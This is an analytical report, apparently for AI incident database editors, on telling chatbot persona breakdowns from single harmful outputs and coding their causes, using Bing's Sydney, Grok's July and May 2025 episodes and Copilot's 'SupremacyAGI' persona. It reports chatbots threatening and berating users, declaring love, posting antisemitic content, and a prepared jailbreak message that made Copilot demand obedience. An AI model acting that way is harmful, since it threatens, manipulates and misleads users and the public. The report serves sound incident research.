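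The OECD's *Grok AI Spreads Politically Biased and Antisemitic Content After 'Improvements'* lists four harm types: human or fundamental rights, psychological, reputational and public interest. Allowing several harms is an advantage over the MIT scheme's single domain, and these four describe the episode fairly well. The record's scope is much looser than AIID's. Its articles start on 6 July, two days before the posts about Hitler, and include complaints about Grok's views on Democrats and Hollywood executives, its blaming of Donald Trump for flood deaths, its replies about Musk and Jeffrey Epstein, and a film clip it misidentified. One article covers an investigation by Ankara prosecutors into insults to Türkiye's president. All concern Grok in the same few days, but not all involve a change of character.

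The monitor also classifies each article separately, and its classifications conflict. It classed The Inquisitr's article about Grok blaming Trump and Musk for the flood deaths as an incident, because the claims were misleading and harmed communities. It classed Breitbart's article about Grok blaming Trump as "complementary information", the OECD's term for context that is neither an incident nor a hazard. It classed a NewsBytes article on Grok's bias against Democrats as a hazard, but other outlets' articles on the same replies as incidents. Differences in the articles' wording might explain some of this, but an editor should not treat one article's classification as a finding about the event.

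Other episodes that an editor might keep together are split by date. Replika is a companion chatbot, sold as a character with whom the user forms a relationship. Its maker removed erotic roleplay in early 2023, and the monitor has two records of the resulting distress: the OECD's *Replika AI Chatbot's Removal of Sexual Features Causes Emotional Harm to Users* (2023), dated 13 February, and *Emotional Harm After Replika AI Chatbot Removes Intimate Features* (2023), dated 18 March. The monitor's four-day limit on adding articles would produce this split, and it would normally keep xAI's explanation of 12 July out of the record that began on 6 July.

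A year after Sydney, another Microsoft chatbot, Copilot, suggested self-harm, dismissed a user's post-traumatic stress disorder and identified itself as the Joker, according to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024). The monitor concluded that Copilot's messages led directly to psychological harm. The Bing record's harm field contains no such finding, though Bing had told people that it could ruin them. The difference probably reflects which articles the software received more than which chatbot caused more distress.

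The AIAAIC Repository defines an incident more broadly. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes its definition, which covers a sudden event that becomes public in the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". Sydney and Grok's July posts both qualify because they caused a public crisis for their operators. Gemini's self-deprecating loops fit the word "sudden" less well, since users reported them over several weeks. AIAAIC also records issues separately from incidents. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) counted 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, so a search for precedents should cover both.

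### One incident, several incidents or a variant

AIID distinguishes reports from incidents when dividing an episode. A report is a document, such as a news story or a company's apology, while an incident is the event that one or more reports describe. In 2022 the database added a third concept, the variant, because its editors expected generative models to produce far more failures than they could index one by one. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines a variant as an incident that has the same causative factors, similar harms and the same intelligent systems as a known one. Editors list a variant under the first incident of its kind, and it needs no report from outside the database. McGregor and his colleagues also hoped that collections of variants would supply examples for safety testing.

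Version 2 of the editorial guide, which Atherton and McGregor published on 1 October 2026, asks only for "substantially similar" causes. It gives editors this sequence:

1. If the report adds information about an event already in the database, attach it to that incident. Later lawsuits, apologies and regulators' findings belong there too.
2. If the event is distinct but has the same system, substantially similar causes and similar harms, consider making it a variant.
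3. If the actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm differ in a meaningful way, create a new incident and link it to the earlier one where useful.
4. If there is no qualifying event, record an issue or leave the report out.

The guide recommends linking records, rather than treating one as a variant of another, when the system is unknown or the mechanism differs substantially. Editors may keep repeated events separate if merging them would hide distinct people, places, responses or historical significance. For a campaign, they can create one record for the whole and others for individual events within it, if each event has its own details worth retrieving, such as a victim, a date or a consequence. The guide warns against creating a record for every post.

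Under the first step, Roose's conversation with Sydney and Microsoft's turn limits belong in one record, because Microsoft imposed the limits in response. The quarrel over the date and the threat to von Hagen belong in separate records, because they occurred in different conversations with different people, even though newspapers reported them together.

The variant test is harder to apply. All three conversations involved the new Bing, so the system matches, assuming Microsoft did not change the model during the week. The causes are less certain. Microsoft blamed long sessions, which fits Roose's conversation but probably not the threat to von Hagen. The harms also differ, because an argument about a film, a threat and an unwanted declaration of love are not substantially similar. On present evidence, the three should be classed as linked incidents, not variants of one another.

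Von Hagen and Lazar are a better pair for the variant test because Bing threatened both. AIID puts them in a single record dated 14 February, two days before Lazar posted his recording. A single record is reasonable if it covers a series of threats, but its date then marks only the start of the series. Gupta's complaint of November 2022 describes similar rudeness from a chatbot that Microsoft had based on earlier models. Because the system may be different, linking the complaint to the record is safer than coding it as a variant.

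An editor could also borrow the campaign rule and create a parent record for Bing's behaviour between its launch on 7 February and the turn limits of 17 February. Sydney was not a campaign, because nobody coordinated it, so this would depart from the rule's wording. The guide allows narrow departures if the editor explains them in the notes. The parent record would be useful because three of the five reports filed under Bing's factual errors are about its manner: Vice's story about Bing berating users, and two from The Verge, one on emotional manipulation and the other on the turn limits. These could support both records, since the guide lets one report support several incidents.

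The record of threats would remain separate under this arrangement because it has named targets and a distinct kind of harm. The case for keeping the quarrel over the date separate is weaker. Its title describes a failure to find film showtimes, which is an ordinary product fault, and it is of interest for what it adds to the wider episode. The extraction of the prompt should stay outside the episode as a linked incident because it was an attack on the system by a person. The factual errors should also be a linked incident, since Bing could have made the same errors while being polite.

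The same tests support most of AIID's choices about the other chatbots. Gemini's loops affected many users between June and early August 2025, but the system and the output were the same, so one record is enough. Grok's two episodes involved the same system but different harms, so they are better linked than treated as variants. The database's separate July 2025 record of Grok's threats against Will Stancil, a Minnesota attorney, is defensible because he was an identifiable target. Tay and Grok cannot be variants of each other because they are different systems, however alike their posts were.

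A parent record for Sydney would improve the counts, but the MIT software would still assign it one domain, so a researcher looking in either of the other two would miss it. Links between the existing records would help more, and an editor could add them without moving any reports.

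## Telling a persona breakdown from a single harmful output

Linking related records helps only if editors agree on which records are related. Chatbots invent facts and produce insults every day without any change of character, so an editor with a transcript needs a way to separate those outputs from an episode like Sydney. Five criteria are worth checking:

- **Departure:** The output departs from the persona the operator intended.
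- **Different self:** The chatbot writes as someone with a name, history, feelings or aims that the intended persona lacks.
- **Persistence:** The change lasts over several turns or recurs across users.
- **Spread:** The same altered manner appears on unrelated topics.
- **No request:** What the user asked for does not account for the change.

The "departure" criterion has the clearest published source, *The Assistant Axis*, which defines persona drift as a slip into harmful or bizarre behaviour that is uncharacteristic of a model's typical persona. The paper also uses a rubric to judge whether a model has taken on another identity, follows conversations for up to 15 turns, and separates deliberate jailbreaks from conversations that go wrong because of their content. The "different self", "persistence over turns" and "no request" criteria adapt those laboratory methods to incident reports.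 The "recurrence across users" and "spread" criteria and the decision rule below are this report's own proposals, and nobody has yet tested them on a large set of incidents.

### Fixing the baseline

To judge whether a chatbot has departed from its persona, an editor needs to know what the operator intended. The best evidence is a behaviour document that the company published before the episode. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, sets default personality and style, among much else. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Like Anthropic's constitution, it is also partly an aspiration. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes it as a "north star" that OpenAI keeps revising, and presents tests of how well the company's models follow it. An editor should therefore use the version in force on the day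 of the episode and expect small mismatches, which are not evidence of a breakdown. If another company has built a product on the model with its own name and manner, that company's instructions are the better baseline.

System prompts are more specific, but few companies publish them. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* names xAI and Anthropic among the few major companies found to do so. Even a published prompt may differ from the one in use. Willison (2025) points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI blamed the July posts partly on a line about not being afraid to offend people, but that this line appears nowhere in the history of its published prompts.

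The baseline should be the persona the operator meant to deploy. The live prompt is evidence of that persona, but it can mislead. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update accidentally restored deprecated instructions. An editor who took those instructions as the baseline would have to conclude that Grok was in character when it offended people. If an operator deliberately writes a hostile character, its hostility is not a persona breakdown, though the harm label still applies.

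For Bing, editors have only a leaked prompt, which instructed the chatbot to be positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging, and to avoid controversial replies. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* disagreed about how far to trust it. One argued that the leaked copies left out example dialogues and contained invented passages, since they mentioned abilities the chatbot could not have had. Another had reproduced the text many times and had seen it change when Microsoft updated Bing. Someone in the thread sensibly suggested asking for the prompt in different ways and distrusting whatever varies. Wording that stays the same could still be wrong, because a model can repeat a mistake.

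An operator's later statement can help show whether an output was a persona breakdown. Microsoft acknowledged replies outside its "designed tone", and xAI wrote that Grok had deviated from its "intended behavior". Companies have an interest in calling embarrassing output unintended, so a document from before the incident is better evidence where one exists.

If nothing is public, the editor can compare the episode with the same product's ordinary replies, preferably from the same week and to similar questions. *The Assistant Axis* recorded each model's default manner by asking it 240 questions under four neutral instructions and once with no instructions. If the same model is still online, asking it a dozen plain questions would be a reasonable smaller version. Advertising and help pages are weaker evidence. An entry that relies on any of these should describe the baseline as inferred.

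### What counts under each criterion

To identify a departure, the editor needs the baseline and the exact passage that conflicts with it. Bing's "You have not been a good user" is clearly a departure, because the leaked prompt asked for positive replies. A polite answer with a wrong earnings figure clearly doesn't qualify, because the chatbot's tone and its treatment of the user have not changed. The amount of harm does not measure departure. In *The Assistant Axis*, prompts to play an angel and a demon moved models about equally far from their default, although the demon gave harmful answers more often.

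The rubric for different self has three grades. A model fully plays a role if it takes on the role without mentioning that it is an AI, and partly plays it if it shows some of the role's attributes but still identifies as an AI. A model that does not take on the role gets the lowest grade. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from. It answered that Alibaba had developed it, but after the researchers altered its internal activity, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Incident coders should add claims of feelings and aims to the rubric, because Bing kept describing itself as a chatbot while it wrote about love and fear.

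A chatbot's use of another name is poor evidence of a persona breakdown on its own. Sydney, which Roose called "the other persona" in a passage quoted by Daring Fireball's *Bing, the Most Exciting Product in Tech* (2023), was Microsoft's own code name for the chatbot. Bing broke a confidentiality rule by using it, but did not necessarily adopt another persona. Grok 4 is a clearer example of a strange name without a persona breakdown. Soon after its release, users who asked for its surname could get the answer "MechaHitler". According to the company's explanation in Willison's *xAI* (2025), the model had no surname, searched the web for one and found the viral meme.

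Persistence requires either several consecutive replies or outputs from at least two users, each with their own evidence. In the quarrel over the date, Willison reproduces five replies in which Bing accuses or rebukes the user, from "You are wasting my time and yours" to an ultimatum. A single insult followed by a normal answer does not meet the criterion unless other users report the same thing. Brief lapses are common in products built for role-play. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) notes that characters tend to break in long dialogues and when the scenario changes.

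To count as spread, the altered manner must appear on at least two unrelated subjects. Bing meets this criterion because it acted offended about both film showtimes and press coverage. If a chatbot is abusive only about one politician, bias on that subject is the simpler explanation. The editor should also check that the manner has spread, and not just a topic. In May 2025, according to PolitiFact, Grok brought up "white genocide" unprompted, but repeating a subject is not by itself a new persona.

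To establish that the user didn't request the behaviour, the editor needs the preceding turns. The editor can then ask whether the chatbot would have produced something similar while keeping its intended persona and doing what the user asked. If a user asks for a villain's speech and gets one, the request explains the villainous language. Requests to adopt a persona can greatly increase harmful answers. When *The Assistant Axis* combined harmful questions with instructions to adopt a compliant persona, models gave harmful answers in 65.3 to 88.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent for the questions alone.

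The same study found that emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about AI also moved models away from their usual persona, but influencing a reply is weaker than requesting it. A user who mentions shaking hands at a pottery class has not asked for a strange reply. Bing's conversation about its memory is a clear case of persona breakdown. The user pointed out that a box was empty, and Bing answered that it did not know what to do and asked "who we were in the previous session". The user asked how this made it feel only after that reply. Bing's later lines about being sad and scared partly answer that question, so the earlier reply is better evidence.

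### The decision rule

An episode counts as a persona breakdown if it meets three criteria (departure, persistence and no request) and at least one of two others (different self or spread). The persistence criterion excludes a single harmful output, however shocking. Requiring a different self or spread excludes a chatbot that is merely short-tempered about one subject, which an editor can record as a fault of tone.

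The editor can mark each criterion "known" or "potential", using GMF's confidence terms, and give the overall judgement the lowest confidence among the criteria it relies on. If evidence for a required criterion is missing, the editor should mark the entry "undetermined", because a missing transcript does not show that the chatbot stayed in character.

| Criterion | Sydney | Grok, July 2025 | Bing's factual errors |
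|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | Known | Known | No |
| Persistence | Known | Known | Known |
| No request | Known | Potential | Known |
| Different self | Known | Potential | No |
| Spread | Known | Potential | Known |
| **Result** | Persona breakdown (known) | Persona breakdown (potential) | No persona breakdown |

#### Sydney

The Bing episode meets all five criteria, though not every famous line counts as evidence. Roose's request for a "shadow self" explains much of Bing's stated wish to be free, but not why Bing went back to declaring its love after he had asked about a rake. Microsoft suggested that the model sometimes reflected users' tone, and said this took a lot of prompting. That explanation does not fit the argument over the date very well, because the user contradicted Bing repeatedly but stayed polite, once offering reasons and once asking how to help Bing believe them.

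Von Hagen's question explains why Bing compared its rules with his safety, but not why it threatened to report him to the authorities. Much of the same reply is in character, though. Bing restates, almost word for word, the leaked rule about offering a similar but harmless task. The editor should quote the sentences that break character rather than attribute the whole reply to Sydney.

Under the rule, the AI Incident Database's separate records of the "unintended persona" and the threats clearly qualify as persona breakdowns. The record of the quarrel over the date is less certain on its own, because the quarrel concerns one subject and Bing kept its name. It qualifies only if the editor accepts phrases such as "You have lost my trust and respect" as signs of a different self, so "potential" is a fair grade.

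#### Grok in July 2025

There is strong evidence of departure even without xAI's apology. According to Fortune (2025), the new instructions allowed politically incorrect views only if they were substantiated, and Grok's insinuations about Jewish surnames and praise for Hitler's methods do not meet that condition. On persistence, xAI stated that the faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 p.m. the next day. Many users saw the posts during that time, but the 16-hour figure measures how long the code was running, not how long Grok behaved abnormally.

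It is harder to establish whether users asked for the posts. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust and that other users prompted it for violent rape narratives. Those posts are weak evidence of a breakdown because the users got roughly what they were seeking. But Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references without any prompting, and a question about which historical figure could deal with a problem does not require the answer "Hitler". Some posts therefore meet the criterion. Because xAI deleted many of the posts, "potential" is the safer grade until an editor has the full threads.

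The evidence that Grok adopted a different self has a similar gap. The Intercept (2025) writes that Grok named itself MechaHitler, but a user may have offered the name first. The evidence that the behaviour spread across topics includes an accusation, in the AI Incident Database's collected reports, that Israel was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. It also includes crude insults to Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, quoted by the Lemkin Institute. The insults answered provocative prompts, so they are also inconclusive. An editor who had only the provoked posts should code them as user-elicited toxic content.

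#### Bing's factual errors

Bing's factual errors meet three of the criteria: they recurred, they ranged over unrelated subjects and nobody had asked for them. In Microsoft's launch demonstration, Bing gave the clothing company Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65 when the figure was $2.00. Fortune (2023) adds that users saw it describe future events in the past tense and get basic questions about the current year wrong. A rule that accepted any three criteria would class ordinary inaccuracy as a persona breakdown, so departure has to be a required criterion.

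Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain how a chatbot can be wrong while staying in character. Suppose a model finished training before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and has no access to the web. If it names France as champion, it gives the answer a helpful, knowledgeable person would have given in 2018. Bing's mistake about the *Avatar* film may have had a similar source, since, according to its leaked prompt, its internal knowledge ended in 2021. The exchange would have been a factual error if Bing had stopped at the wrong date, but the accusations that followed made it a persona breakdown.

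Editors also need to check that alleged errors are real. Willison repeated a claim that Bing had made up a 16-foot cord for a cordless vacuum cleaner, then apologised when a corded version turned up.

### Whether the character exists only for readers

A sceptic could accept that all these outputs were real but deny that they showed a single character. On this view, users posted the oddest replies from a very large number of conversations, journalists gave them a name, and readers combined them into a personality.

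Shanahan and colleagues' account of chatbot behaviour as role-play supports part of this objection. In their account, the prompt describes a character, and the model continues the text as someone fitting that description might. Each exchange adds to the description, so a user can lead the model, deliberately or by accident, into playing a character its designers never intended. The characters come from the training text and include the rejected lover of romantic fiction and the machine that attacks people to protect itself.

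On this view, the model is not committed even to the new part. The paper compares this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on one. In the same way, several characters remain possible at each point in a conversation, and each new reply narrows the range. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that there is no authentic voice underneath. They limit the argument to base models and say that the effect of later training is unclear, so it is less certain that the argument applies to commercial chatbots.

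If they are right, it would be a mistake to describe Sydney as a hidden being that escaped from Bing. An incident record does not need that claim. It needs evidence that, for a time, the chatbot's replies fitted a markedly different part, and persistence can provide some. Suppose that one reply in a hundred turned hostile by chance, independently of the others. The probability of five hostile replies in a row would be

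0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in ten billion. Five such replies are very unlikely to be separate accidents. But they do not require a second character stored in the model either. A language model chooses each next token, a word or piece of a word, from a distribution

P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ),

where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far, including the chatbot's own replies. Once one hostile reply is in the text, hostility is part of what the model continues.

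The user may also be keeping the change going. *The Assistant Axis* found that a model's position relative to its default persona depended more on the user's latest message than on its position one reply earlier. A long run of strange replies may therefore reflect a long run of similar messages. A change of subject helps test this. Practical questions usually kept the models in that study close to their default, so Roose's question about a rake was an unintended test. Bing went back to professing love afterwards, which suggests that his latest message was not the only thing sustaining the behaviour. However, this is only one conversation, with a model that was not in the study.

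Seeing the same behaviour with several users helps distinguish a persona breakdown from a single harmful output, because separate conversations do not normally share text. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* collects screenshots from several users and points to the same failures and repetitive style, which suggests a common cause in the product. This pattern does not show that every user spoke to one continuous Sydney, since models trained on the same stories could adopt the same role independently. Some of the conversations were also connected, because Bing could find articles about itself on the web and Grok read the threads it was replying to.

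Recurrence also does not show how common the behaviour was. If one conversation in 10,000 turned hostile, a million conversations would produce 100 hostile transcripts, though most users would have noticed nothing. Microsoft reported that 71 percent of ratings for Bing's answers were favourable, but gave no rate for hostile conversations.

The chatbot's rudeness across several topics is evidence against the narrower explanation that it had learned something bad about one subject. It does not show that the chatbot had an aim, because a general instruction to match other people's tone could also have made it rude about floods, films and Polish politics.

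Two checks would make the judgement less dependent on the reader's impression. If the same version is still available, an editor can regenerate the suspect reply several times from the same point in the conversation. Shanahan and colleagues propose regeneration for telling invented facts from stable errors, and the method is easy to adapt to tone. If nine replies out of ten are hostile, the conversation strongly favours a hostile character, while one in ten suggests that the original reply was due to chance. The other check can be done with archived text. A colleague who has not read the news coverage receives the suspect replies mixed with ordinary ones from the same product, without names or dates, and sorts them by apparent speaker. If the colleague cannot separate the two groups, the editor should reconsider whether the character changed.

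## Assigning the cause to operator, user or model

An editor who has established that a chatbot's character changed still has to record what changed it. A persona shift can have three origins:

- **Operator-induced:** The operator changed something, such as the system prompt, the software around the model or the model itself. The change need not have been deliberate.
- **User-elicited:** A user asked for the new character or pushed the chatbot towards it.
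- **Emergent:** The shift came from the model's own dispositions, without a relevant change by the operator or any request or pressure from the user.

An operator's edit and a user's message both leave records that someone may publish. A shift is emergent only if neither caused it, so an editor cannot confidently code it as emergent without seeing the prompt or the conversation.

One episode may need several codes because it usually contains many outputs with different triggers. A single output can also have two causes that only work together. Suppose a chatbot with its normal instructions gives hateful replies to 0.1 percent of polite posts and 1 percent of hateful ones. A faulty update to the instructions raises those rates to 1 percent and 30 percent. Restoring the instructions would cut the rate for hateful posts by 29 percentage points, but so would replacing the hateful posts with polite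 ones. These reductions add up to 58 points, nearly twice the 30 percent rate, so there is no sensible way to divide the blame between the update and the posts. The editor should therefore enter both codes.

### Grok in July 2025

xAI, Musk and outside commentators gave different explanations of Grok's antisemitic posts. On 12 July xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot. *Groks instructies*, an unofficial copy of the company's full statement, lists eleven old instructions that the update added to Grok's prompt. They told Grok to be "maximally based" (internet slang for holding opinions without apology), to be extremely sceptical of mainstream authority, and to reply in the same language as the post, among other things.

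xAI then ran ablations, removing individual lines of the prompt and repeating the same inputs to see whether the unwanted behaviour became less common. It named three lines as responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another instructed it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and the third to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread.

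This explanation fits the timing, since the worst posts came within a day of the update. It also fits a report by the newsletter writer thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, that the public account had gone wrong but the private Grok tab had not. If xAI had retrained a model that served both, both should have changed. In August Lily Lim, the company's head of legal affairs, told members of Congress in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider that nobody had altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. She called the problem "a bug, plain and simple".

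xAI's explanation is still incomplete. The statement does not give the number of posts tested or the rate of hateful replies with and without each line, so outsiders cannot check the result. Removing lines one at a time can also miss a cause when two lines do much the same work. If "maximally based" and "not afraid to offend" each encouraged offensive replies, removing either one might change little because the other remained. xAI mentions "multiple ablations and experiments", which may have included combinations, but it does not describe them.

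The update also cannot have caused anything Grok wrote before 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The Daily Dot reports that users were sharing strange replies dating back to 5 July. xAI had changed the published prompt over that weekend. thezvi quotes Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, describing a large edit that removed cautions about trusting X posts and web searches. An editor should code the earlier replies separately because a different operator change may have caused them.

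Several commentators doubted that a prompt could have had such a large effect. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was more likely. Thezvi thought the same wording would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. But Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute said in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) that a single sentence could fundamentally change how these systems respond.

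Both sceptics commented on the published line about "politically incorrect" claims before 12 July. They had not seen the eleven extra instructions, so xAI's statement answers part of their objection. The disagreement would not change the origin code, because xAI is both Grok's developer and its operator. Changing the prompt and retraining the model are different mechanisms, but the shift would be operator-induced in either case.

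Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users. This fits one exchange, where a user asked which historical figure could deal with "this problem", since the question invited an extreme answer. It does not explain why Grok became so compliant that day, or why it made the unprompted Nazi references that Engadget reported. Messing thought Musk was partly right but that manipulation by users could not account for all the posts. Musk's and xAI's explanations are compatible, because an instruction to reflect a post's tone would make a chatbot easier to lead. But Musk drew attention to the users, while xAI later pointed to a fault in its own code.

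The mirroring explanation also needs care, because a user may tag Grok with a neutral question in a thread full of other people's hate speech. The thread then contributes to the reply even though the user did not push for it. An editor should record the hate speech as a trigger, and use the user-elicited code only if the user, or somebody trying to provoke the chatbot, pushed it towards the new character.

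Mirroring also explains Grok's best-known post less well than xAI's statement implies. In its reply to the "Cindy Steinberg" account, Grok matched the account's hostility but not its opinion. The antisemitic content may have come from other replies in the thread, the model's training text or both. Only the full thread could show whether another user introduced it before Grok did.

In July, members of Congress asked xAI why people should not conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data and parameters. Lim replied that the company had not altered the parameters. That did not answer the question, because unchanged parameters can still contain a disposition that a new instruction brings out. Messing similarly said that a model is unlikely to reproduce hateful phrases that were absent from its training data.

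Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* speculates that Grok was imitating Musk, because one reply about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein was written as if Musk were speaking. It also reports Walls's guess that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before its launch. If so, the difference between the public and private versions would be weak evidence about retraining. Neither idea has enough support to be recorded as a cause.

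On this evidence, the operator-induced code is "known" for posts made while the update was live, because xAI confirmed the update twice even though doing so was embarrassing. The claim that three particular lines were responsible should be marked "potential". The user-elicited code should also be marked "potential" until an editor has the full threads. The model's own contribution is unknown.

### Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025

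The cause is clearer for Grok's behaviour two months earlier. On 14 May Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to unrelated answers. *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) describes a user who asked how often the television company HBO had changed its name. Grok answered correctly, then moved on to South African farm attacks. Another user asked Grok to explain a post by the Pope in terms of the video game Fortnite, and the answer ended with the same subject. These were ordinary questions, so the users had not prompted the topic.

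xAI said that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Axios' *Musk's xAI blames Grok's "white genocide" responses on unauthorized update* (2025) adds that, according to the company, the change had bypassed its code review. The replies support this explanation. One subject appeared suddenly across many conversations and, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, disappeared within hours. A general fault in the model would be unlikely to produce so narrow a pattern.

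The operator-induced code is therefore "known", although xAI denied authorising the edit. The person responsible had access to the company's production prompt, and the word "unauthorized" describes a failure of its internal controls. Gruber (2025) pointed out that the statement's passive wording omitted who made the change. An editor should record that person's name as "unknown" rather than infer it from the subject of the replies.

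In a response to Fortune, Grok attributed its behaviour to an instruction from its creators to accept the genocide claim as real. xAI later confirmed in a statement that an instruction existed, but did not confirm Grok's wording of it.

In May, Grok also expressed doubt that six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company attributed this to the same change. The OECD's *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* combines the two behaviours in one record and calls them a malfunction. But an instruction about South Africa would not obviously affect answers about the Holocaust. Without the text of the edit, the Holocaust replies can be coded as operator-induced only at the "potential" level.

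xAI had blamed an employee's prompt change once before. In February 2025 Grok was ignoring sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, wrote that a colleague had added the instruction thinking it would help. After the May episode the company promised that employees would no longer be able to modify the prompt without review. Its July statement describes its usual tests but does not make clear whether the faulty update had gone through them.

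### Sydney

Microsoft blamed Bing's behaviour on sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about what it was answering, and on the model copying the user's tone. Confusion in a long session would be an emergent fault, because a user who keeps asking ordinary questions has not asked for a new character. Copied tone is at least partly user-elicited. Because these origins differ, an editor should not enter Microsoft's explanation as a single cause.

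The evidence for session length is weaker than it looks, because a long session contains more replies that could go wrong. If each reply had the same small probability p of turning hostile, the chance of at least one hostile reply in a session of n replies would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each reply independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile reply is about 0.5 percent in a conversation with five replies, 1.5 percent with 15 and 5.8 percent with 60. Long sessions would therefore produce a disproportionate share of the alarming transcripts even if length had no effect on the model. To show that length mattered, Microsoft would have needed to compare the rate of hostile replies early and late in conversations. Its post of 15 February contains no such comparison.

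Microsoft's limit of five turns per session might have tested whether long sessions caused the hostile replies, but Bing also began refusing to discuss Sydney or its feelings. If hostile replies then became rarer, either change could have been the reason.

Some hostility also came too early, or with too little provocation, for Microsoft's explanation to account for it. The threat to von Hagen probably appeared near the start of a conversation, and The Register traces the quarrel over the date to a question about cinema times. Mollman reports that when Fortune asked Microsoft about Gupta's November 2022 complaint, the company pointed to a blog post by Jordi Ribas, its head of search and AI, that also gave very long sessions as the cause. That explanation did not address the trigger Gupta had described, a comparison with another robot.

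Microsoft's first explanation also predates some of the evidence. GeekWire dates it to the evening before Roose's column appeared, so it cannot be an analysis of the public reaction to his transcript or cover the threat that Lazar recorded the following day.

Outside researchers suspected that the fault predated the new model. Ben Schmidt, of the data-mapping company Nomic, wrote that Sydney seemed to have shown some of the same problems during trials in India and Indonesia. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, first suspected that Gupta's complaint was a hoax but concluded it was genuine. If they were right, the cause may lie in something the earlier and later versions shared, such as training dialogues or instructions, and not only in the new model. However, neither had access to the systems, and similarities between a few conversations cannot show which shared part was responsible.

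Session length might explain when Bing's tone changed, but not why it threatened people or declared love. Shanahan and colleagues' account of chatbot behaviour as role play could explain the threats and declarations of love, but they did not test it on Bing.

Roose's request for a "shadow self" supports coding the answer it produced as user-elicited. The quarrel over the date is better coded as emergent and "potential", since the user asked an ordinary question and stayed polite. Whether the operator induced the behaviour remains unknown. Microsoft was making daily releases that week, and without a list of the changes, nobody outside the company can rule out one of them as the cause.

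### Copilot and the "SupremacyAGI" persona

In February 2024 users circulated a prepared message that made Microsoft's Copilot present itself as "SupremacyAGI". The message gave the chatbot that name and treated its authority over people as established fact, and Copilot went on to demand obedience. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Exploit Causes Threatening and Manipulative Responses* describes the character as "godlike" and classifies the event as a malfunction or misuse. The user-elicited code is "known" for this incident because the message supplied the main features of the persona.

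To apply this code consistently, an editor has to distinguish requested role-play from pressure. In requested role-play, a user openly asks for a character and the chatbot plays it. A villain's threats within an agreed story are expected, unless the chatbot continues after the user asks it to stop. In pressure cases, a user may insist on a false premise, ask a leading question or provoke the chatbot until it goes further than the user's words required. The SupremacyAGI message is closer to pressure, because users presented the character as real instead of asking for a performance.

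An ordinary question neither asks the chatbot to play a character nor pushes it towards one. Examples are the question about HBO and "What do you think?", which caused a problem with Grok 4 soon after its launch. According to xAI, quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI then changed the prompt to require independent analysis. The user did not elicit the model's behaviour, but the search results shaped the answer, so an editor should record them as a trigger too.

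Screenshots can make a user's pressure on the chatbot look like an ordinary question. Thezvi warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so the visible text may not be everything the model received. Repeated results can also mislead. If a hundred users paste the same prepared message into Copilot, their results show that the message works reliably, but they are not a hundred independent cases of the chatbot changing character.

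Microsoft treated the persona as an exploit. That explanation fits the replies to the prepared message, but an editor should not extend it to every disturbing reply from Copilot that week. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* attributes some replies about mental health and suicide to deliberate manipulation, but also mentions at least one user who reported harmful replies without it. An editor should code that user's conversation separately and list its origin as unknown unless the full text confirms the report, in which case "emergent" becomes a possible code.

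### Testing the MIT fields

The MIT scheme codes the July Grok episode as "AI" and "unintentional". In the AI Incident Database's wording, both fields describe how a source presents the event, so editors can code the same posts differently depending on whose explanation they follow.

| Explanation of the July posts | Entity | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Grok malfunctioned | AI | Unintentional |
| Users manipulated Grok (Musk) | Human | Intentional |
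| A faulty update changed Grok's instructions (xAI) | Human | Unintentional |

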